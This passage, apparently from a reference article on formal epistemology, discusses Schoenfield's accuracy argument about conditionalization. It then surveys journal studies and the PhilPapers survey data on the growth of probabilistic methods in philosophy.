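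In 2017 Miriam Schoenfield proved that, in general, the plan with the best expected accuracy is to conditionalize on the proposition that one has *learned* E, rather than on E. Here, the trick is the only case in which all the woman learns is that the table looks red, so in that case the plan requires her to be certain of the trick. But she cannot carry out the plan, because she does not know that this is all she has learned. The two ways of updating agree if people can always tell what their evidence is. So the usual argument from accuracy to conditionalization depends on whether people can always tell this, a question that Bayesians had mostly left to others.

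### Is the gap closing?

Several philosophers have tried to measure how the use of formal methods has changed. Brian Weatherson's *A big-data contribution to the history of philosophy* (2020) covers about 32,000 articles published in twelve leading English-language journals from 1876 to 2013. It uses *topic modelling*, in which a program sorts articles into groups, not specified in advance, by finding words that tend to occur together.

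One of the groups was recognisably formal epistemology, with "credence", "bet" and "lottery" among its typical words. Weatherson found 375 articles in it, 1.2 per cent of the total, with more from 2012 than from any other year. Over time, such work came to fill a much larger share of general journals such as *Mind* and the *Philosophical Review*. As a graduate student, Weatherson had seen his own research on probability as a mixture of philosophy of science and philosophy of language. When he applied for jobs, he called it epistemology to see whether people would accept that. He thinks nobody in that position would worry about the label now.

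The program nevertheless put formal epistemology in a different group from both knowledge and justification, but *Classifying the One Hundred Topics and SubTopics*, another part of the study, treats all three as clear cases of epistemology. So formal epistemology has become part of epistemology while keeping its own vocabulary.

Fletcher, Knobe and colleagues (2021), in *Changing Use of Formal Methods in Philosophy*, used human readers to examine 909 papers from the journal *Philosophical Studies*, from three years in the late 2000s and three in the late 2010s. Students picked out papers in which formal notation contributed to the argument. Two of the four researchers then classified each of these papers by method and subject, and a third settled disagreements. "Probabilistic" methods included probability theory, decision theory, game theory, statistics and causal modelling. The table gives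 numbers of papers, with percentages of all the papers from each period.

| | 2005, 2007 and 2009 (370 papers) | 2015, 2017 and 2019 (539 papers) |
|---|---|---|
| Logic or set theory, any subject | 57 (15.4%) | 79 (14.7%) |
| Probabilistic methods, any subject | 11 (3.0%) | 50 (9.3%) |
| Probability theory in epistemology | 4 (1.08%) | 14 (2.60%) |
| Modal logic in epistemology | 9 (2.43%) | 10 (1.86%) |

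The share of papers using probabilistic methods tripled, while the share using logic hardly changed. (Modal logic, in the last row, includes epistemic logic.) In both periods, most papers used no formal methods.

The evidence for epistemology is much thinner than the evidence for the overall trend, because it rests on a rise from four papers to 14. Across all subjects, the increase in probability theory alone was not statistically significant (p = 0.094), though the increase in probabilistic methods as a whole was. The researchers also recorded a paper's subject only if the paper had passed the first check for formal methods, so we don't know how many epistemology papers the journal published in each period. Part of the rise could have come from the journal publishing more epistemology.

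A single journal may also be unrepresentative, and a change of editorial policy could have affected the result, as a reader pointed out in the discussion of *Evidence for a Probabilistic Turn in Philosophy*, a blog post by the same researchers. Joshua Knobe reported there that all eight papers that used statistics were experimental philosophy, research that tests verdicts about cases on members of the public. One was from the earlier period and seven were from the later. So some of the growth comes from philosophers who study thought experiments, not those who build models of rational belief.

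Branden Fitelson suggested that the Formal Epistemology Workshop had contributed to the increase. Knobe agreed, but found it puzzling that several unrelated areas of philosophy had moved the same way at the same time. Psychology and research on artificial intelligence had also turned from logic towards probability.

More papers with probabilities in them would not necessarily bring the traditions together, since a journal can print both kinds of paper without their authors reading one another. There is also some evidence that formal epistemology has moved away from full belief, the central concept of traditional epistemology. Kinney (2022), in *Diachronic trends in the topic distributions of formal epistemology abstracts*, applied a topic model to abstracts from 2000 to 2020 that the online index PhilPapers classifies as formal epistemology. Probabilistic techniques became more prominent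 over that period, while logical theories of belief revision, which are about full belief, became much less so. The study measures each topic's share of attention, not the number of papers on it, and covers only abstracts.

Surveys of opinion suggest that few philosophers want to exclude either style. In 2020 PhilPapers invited 7,685 philosophers from around the world to take part in a survey, and 1,785 completed it. One question asked which methods are the most useful or important, and respondents could accept as many as they liked. PhilPapers' *Survey Results* gives these figures for the 1,733 who answered:

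| Method | Accept or lean towards | Reject or lean against |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual analysis | 71% | 12% |
| Empirical philosophy | 60% | 14% |
| Formal philosophy | 56% | 13% |
| Intuition-based philosophy | 49% | 29% |
| Linguistic philosophy | 46% | 22% |
| Conceptual engineering | 39% | 21% |
| Experimental philosophy | 33% | 36% |

Since 71 per cent of respondents accepted conceptual analysis and 56 per cent accepted formal philosophy, at least 26 per cent must have accepted both, allowing for rounding. Only about one in eight was against either of them. However, the question was about philosophy in general, and someone who values logic in the study of language may have no interest in Bayesian epistemology. In *Editors' thoughts*, Bourget and Chalmers call this perhaps the most controversial question in the survey and concede that "formal philosophy" may have been too broad an option.

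A more specialised question was whether belief or credence is more fundamental. Of the 774 philosophers who answered, 31 per cent chose belief, 31 per cent chose credence and 20 per cent chose neither. Another 367, or about a third of those who saw the question, skipped it or said they were not familiar enough with it. Only 9 per cent did so for the question on the analysis of knowledge, the topic that Gettier made famous.
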